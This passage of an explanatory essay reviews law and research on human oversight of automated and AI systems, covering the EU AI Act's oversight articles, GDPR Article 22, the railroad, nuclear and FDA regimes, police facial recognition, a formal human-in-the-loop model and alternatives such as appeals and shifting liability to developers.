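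Slower work can also overload a reviewer. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities and more information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, which would have let them focus on the grades most likely to be wrong.

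In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose dividing oversight into several layers. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, developers watch for problems across many cases and retrain the system, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's report while a safety officer checks whether the software's accuracy is drifting.

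### Three models for regulating the system

US law already regulates some combinations of people and machines in this broader way. Crootof and colleagues describe three examples, which differ mainly in how much detail the regulator puts into binding rules.

Federal Railroad Administration regulations set detailed requirements for systems that automatically stop a train to prevent an accident. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, so that the operator stays aware of the situation and doesn't rely too much on the machine. The system must explain its automatic actions and warn the operator in time to act. Displays may use no more than seven colours, and urgent information belongs in the centre of the operator's view. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience.

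Nuclear regulation relies on licensing and detailed guidance. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators uncovered the reactor core by mistake. An instrument had shown an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Certain applicants for a construction permit must now submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spells out these principles in a 563-page guide, separate from the regulation, that covers alarms, workstations and automation.

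The FDA gives medical device makers more freedom. It requires makers of certain devices, such as chest compression machines, to test whether the intended users can use them effectively, but its general guidance calls for an interface that is "logical and intuitive to use" and leaves the design to the company. The FDA focuses more on where people will use a device, since a screen that is clear in a quiet office may be useless in a moving ambulance. This flexibility makes sense because patients, nurses and paramedics vary more than train operators do.

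Crootof, Kaminski and Price call these regimes successful, but they describe what the rules require without giving accident rates from before and after the rules took effect. They also acknowledge that such heavy regulation is costly and may be harder to justify where mistakes don't kill people. All three agencies have expert staff and pursue a fairly simple goal, preventing injury and death. A regulator who wants a reviewer to protect dignity has no count comparable to injuries and deaths to check.

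### Interface, training and authority

Crootof and colleagues draw broader lessons from these regimes and from human factors research. The machine has to show people what they need to know and respond when they intervene. It may need to respond differently to different people. For example, a doctor may report that a diagnostic program misdiagnosed one patient, while the head of the practice may report the same error in many patients. The system should also have a safe default for when it fails, such as stopping. Handing control to a human is a poor default when that person has no time to react.

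Training has to cover the failures that a person will face. Boeing recommended simulator training for 737 Max pilots only after tests in which pilots used the wrong emergency procedures. Training should also produce the right amount of trust. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, disobeyed orders by correctly treating a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. But teaching people to distrust machines in general would lead them to overrule correct advice too, especially when that advice is surprising.

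The collision of the USS *John McCain* shows that even reasonable distrust of a system can be dangerous. The ship's navigation system had kept malfunctioning, so the captain had put it in manual mode. A warning to be sceptical of the system would not have helped him. He needed to know what manual mode switched off, and the helmsmen needed a display that made clear who was steering. After surveying its crews, the Navy decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical throttles and wheels.

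The reviewer's employer matters as much as the equipment, because it chooses the reviewers, sets their workload and decides whether they can safely disagree with the system. Regulators can also require organisations to test the whole arrangement before using it and to keep records of failures. A useful test of a corrective reviewer would mix known errors into ordinary cases and count both the errors the reviewer catches and the correct answers the reviewer overturns.

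### Police facial recognition

Crootof and colleagues apply their procedure to police software that matches a recorded face to a name. They assume that a regulator wants a human reviewer because wrong matches could lead to false arrests, but they don't argue that a reviewer is the right safeguard.

The reviewer is most likely there to correct errors, which are more common for women and people of color. The regulator might also want someone to answer for a bad arrest, or to slow the police down so that they run fewer searches. A quick, accurate reviewer would correct errors but wouldn't slow the police down.

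A regulator would next have to consider the legal and historical context. Constitutional rules on fair procedure may apply, and recent Supreme Court decisions suggest that police would need a warrant to track someone's location over time with facial recognition. The regulator would have to ask whether adding a human reviewer changes either requirement. The long history of police surveillance of Black communities also matters, because some people object to the power the software gives the police, however accurate it is.

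If the regulator still wants a reviewer to correct errors, the rules should cover the whole system. They could limit police to buying software that meets a minimum accuracy standard and has passed tests with human reviewers. They could also set training requirements, decide whether reviewers are police employees or outside contractors, and protect the jobs of those who report problems. Reporting and audits would let reviewers see how the system performs across many searches.

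These measures address the right problem, but the experiments on discrimination are a reason to test them before relying on them. The software selects faces that resemble the suspect, so a wrong match will often look convincing. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may simply agree with it. The regulator could have reviewers compare the faces before they see the software's score, and measure whether that helps.

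Crootof, Kaminski and Price think that even a well-designed review would probably not make the police more accountable or address systemic racism, and that critics could plausibly call it "ethics washing". Even if a reviewer caught every wrong match, the police could still use the software to correctly identify people at a protest. Preventing that would require limits on when the police may use the software.

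## How existing oversight laws measure up

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, such as software that sifts job applications. Crootof and colleagues called the 2021 draft an "anti-example".

Crootof, Kaminski and Price thought the draft EU AI Act got much right. It would have required providers, the companies that build AI systems, to assess risks in advance, design for human oversight, keep logs and report serious incidents. But they also saw five weaknesses, and the final Act fixes some of them better than others.

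### From the draft to the final Act

The clearest improvement is in the requirements for overseers. Under the draft, "users", whom the final Act calls deployers, had to follow the provider's instructions but did not have to train an overseer or give that person any authority. The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The 2026 amendments did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

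This answers most of the objection. Crootof, Kaminski and Price also wanted deployers to protect overseers from overstimulation and schedule shifts to limit fatigue. Article 26 mentions neither, though a regulator could treat both as "necessary support". But the article also preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources, which gives them an argument against detailed staffing rules. There is no evidence that "Humans in the Loop" prompted the change, and the paper had quoted the criticism from earlier work by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius.

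The draft also made nobody responsible for the combined system of human and machine, and the final Act only partly corrects this. Under Article 14, the provider builds oversight measures into the system, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. Under Article 26, the deployer chooses the people who do the overseeing. Neither article expressly requires anyone to test those people on the system before they oversee real decisions. A provider could show that its own testers can override its hiring software, while an employer gives each recruiter 15 seconds per application. A regulator would have to argue that 15 seconds is not the "necessary support" the Act requires.

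Crootof and colleagues also feared that the draft would overload overseers by requiring them to be able to "fully understand" the system, and then leave them to take the blame. The final Act is more realistic, asking for a proper understanding of the system's "relevant" capacities and limitations, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. But overseers must still be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though knowing about a bias doesn't stop people from having it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 protects an overseer who fails at these tasks from becoming a moral crumple zone. Article 26 may even make the overseer easier to blame, because the company can point to that person's training and authority.

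Most providers still assess their own compliance with the Act. Among the sensitive uses it lists, such as hiring, only biometric systems involve outside assessors, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A company that makes hiring software therefore certifies its own product, whereas a nuclear operator needs a licence that the regulator can refuse.

The last objection was that nobody could verify whether an overseer had protected people's rights. Article 14 of the EU AI Act still gives oversight the broad aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with no measure of success. In the terms of "Humans in the Loop", this is a corrective role, and the required stop function adds a resilience role. But "fundamental rights" could also cover dignity or the right to reasons, which require different things of the overseer. The Act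 also doesn't explain why one overseer's idea of fairness should prevail when others reasonably disagree.

The rules on facial recognition are more concrete. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric system, at least two competent people must separately verify it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match can do great harm in those settings.

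Police who use the software to search recorded footage for a suspect must also get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need it for the initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Article 26 also bans untargeted searches with no link to a crime or a missing person.

### The delay and the missing detail

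The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling the same model. An employer could therefore keep using unchanged hiring software from 2027 without ever having to appoint a trained overseer under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

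The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the training that Article 26 requires.

The Commission must write guidelines on both articles, which may clarify how much training and time an overseer needs. A draft European standard also covers human oversight. The German version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where a human cannot technically intervene in real time. These problems are familiar in human factors engineering, but Article 14 names only automation bias. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026. It is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems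 on the market or into service, so it may do less about how employers staff oversight jobs.

### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's older rule on automated decisions, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that 20 of the 41 policies he surveyed restrict "solely" automated decisions. The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation can add someone who approves everything and then argue that the decision is no longer solely automated.

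European guidance tries to close the loophole by requiring human oversight to be "meaningful". In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux note. A company therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by describing its software's score as preparation for a human decision. Courts still have to work out when the later human decision is independent enough to count.

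The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) confirm that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Under US medical device law, however, software can escape review partly because its maker intends a professional to check its recommendations.

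Green reports that Canada's 2021 rules for high-risk AI in federal agencies require a human to make the final decision, but a person can do that by copying the machine's answer. Washington State allows some government uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review", and Colorado requires a human in the loop for significant decisions that rely on facial recognition. The AI Act's requirements of competence, training and authority are easier to check than Canada's rule, because a regulator can ask for training records and examples of decisions that the overseer changed.

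Complying with either the GDPR or the EU's AI Act doesn't guarantee compliance with the other. Baum and Laux explain that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human whose contribution is necessary for the decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone able to correct the process. A bank employee who must approve every loan refusal might satisfy Article 22. But if the software's score has come to shape how the employee sees each case, the bank may need someone else to provide the oversight Article 14 requires.

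### A formal model of the loop

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to define precisely how much a human contributes. They use an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, which can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. If *T* is the machine's procedure and *f* gives the person's answer to each question, together they compute a function written *T*ᶠ.

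A question is a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of possible results. Stopping the machine doesn't count as a result. This gives three kinds of arrangement:

- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries, so the person can only stop the machine or let it finish.
- In endpoint action there is one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
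- In involved interaction there is more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit. This is a Turing reduction.

A route planner could give a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several routes to choose from, or ask a series of questions about where to go and when to stop. All three could satisfy Crootof, Kaminski and Price's definition of a human in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues cite "Humans in the Loop" for the point that even someone who can only refuse to sign off may be an important safeguard.

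The model treats the human as a fixed source of answers, so it cannot be used alone to judge whether a real person could do the job. For example, answering twenty yes-or-no questions can be mathematically equivalent to choosing once from a list of more than a million options, but only the questions are practical for a person. Chiodo and colleagues therefore add a list of ways the loop fails, grouped under the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws.

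They apply the list to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, and didn't warn the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, after 19 minutes with nothing to do. Every part of the system failed, yet criminal liability fell on the operator. Chiodo and colleagues call the operator's role trivial monitoring, although the operator could also steer. The label fits only if taking the wheel counts as stopping the machine rather than changing its decision.

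Chiodo and colleagues argue that "meaningful" or "effective" oversight should require involved interaction, because each question a person asks reveals something about what the machine is doing. They also describe an "unavoidable" trade-off between explainability and responsibility. When a person approves a result once, at the end, it is clear who approved it but not how the machine reached it. After many exchanges, the result is easier to explain, but it is harder to tell which answer or calculation caused any harm.

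The case for the trade-off is an informal argument, because the mathematics classifies arrangements by their real queries but doesn't measure responsibility or explainability. Investigators could sometimes change one recorded answer and rerun the machine to see whether the outcome changes. This would be harder if the new answer led to queries that nobody had answered. A single approval can make responsibility look clearer than it is, since a signature shows who approved a result but not whether that person could have known it was wrong.

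More interaction does not always improve oversight. Many small exchanges may barely affect the result, as Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge, and can also cause approval fatigue. A law that counted questions would encourage companies to ask more, including pointless ones.

### Alternatives to reviewing every decision

Crootof and colleagues suggest other tools that could replace or support a human in the loop, depending on the human's role. Risk assessments, performance targets and audits can help correct errors. Laws can require companies to explain why they automate a decision and to give reasons to the people affected. A right to contest decisions can protect dignity, and making companies pay for the harm they cause can hold them accountable.

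Audits can reveal patterns across cases, but they come too late for someone who loses wages this month to a false fraud finding. A right to contest helps that person directly, but only if they know about the decision and have time to fight it. Many people flagged for fraud by Michigan's software never saw the questionnaires. Article 26 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

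Green is more pessimistic about human oversight. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what oversight policies require of them, and that these policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

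Green's proposal would force agencies to ask whether to automate before they ask whom to put in the loop. But it could keep a worse system in place. Suppose an algorithm makes fewer errors than the officials who now decide, but officials who review its answers add errors. Under Green's test, the failed review would count against using the algorithm, even though the officials make even more errors on their own. Agencies could avoid this by comparing the algorithm alone, the officials alone and the two together, and by holding the existing human process to the same standard of evidence. Green might still object to letting the algorithm decide alone, because he thinks some decisions need human judgment about ethics and context. His proposal also covers only governments, not private employers.

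Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, would let the machine decide first and have a human review its decision only on appeal, as a higher court would. They discuss medical uses such as organ allocation and fertility care. The reviewer could consider facts the machine never had, while most cases would still be decided at the speed of automation.

Appeals can make review more accurate if people are more likely to appeal wrong decisions than correct ones. In the earlier example of a system with 10 errors in 1,000 cases, reviewing every case fixed 5 errors and added about 20. If instead 50 people appeal, including 8 of the 10 with wrong decisions, the same reviewer fixes 4 errors and adds about 1.

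But errors don't always lead to appeals. People may not know that a decision was wrong, or may be too ill or poor to challenge it, and those who benefit from a mistake have little reason to complain. If only 1 of the 10 wrongly treated people appeals, the reviewer can fix at most one error. In organ allocation, a successful appeal may also take an organ from another patient who has no part in the case.

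In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) adopts Crootof, Kaminski and Price's definition of a human in the loop but focuses on the people outside it, especially developers, who can use the human in the loop to avoid liability. They can argue in court that the user was negligent, or write contracts that limit their own liability and require customers to supervise software the customers can't understand. As a result, Tschider writes, "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems." Tschider proposes a statute that would shift liability to the people outside the loop.

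That would give developers a stronger reason to make safer products, but they don't fully control how those products are used. A hospital can buy a good diagnostic tool and then give its doctors no time to check the results. If the developer had to pay for the resulting harm, the hospital would have less reason to hire more doctors. Courts can instead divide the blame, as the Miami jury did in the Tesla case. Dividing it fairly requires evidence about design, training and workload, which an injured person may struggle to get from the companies involved.
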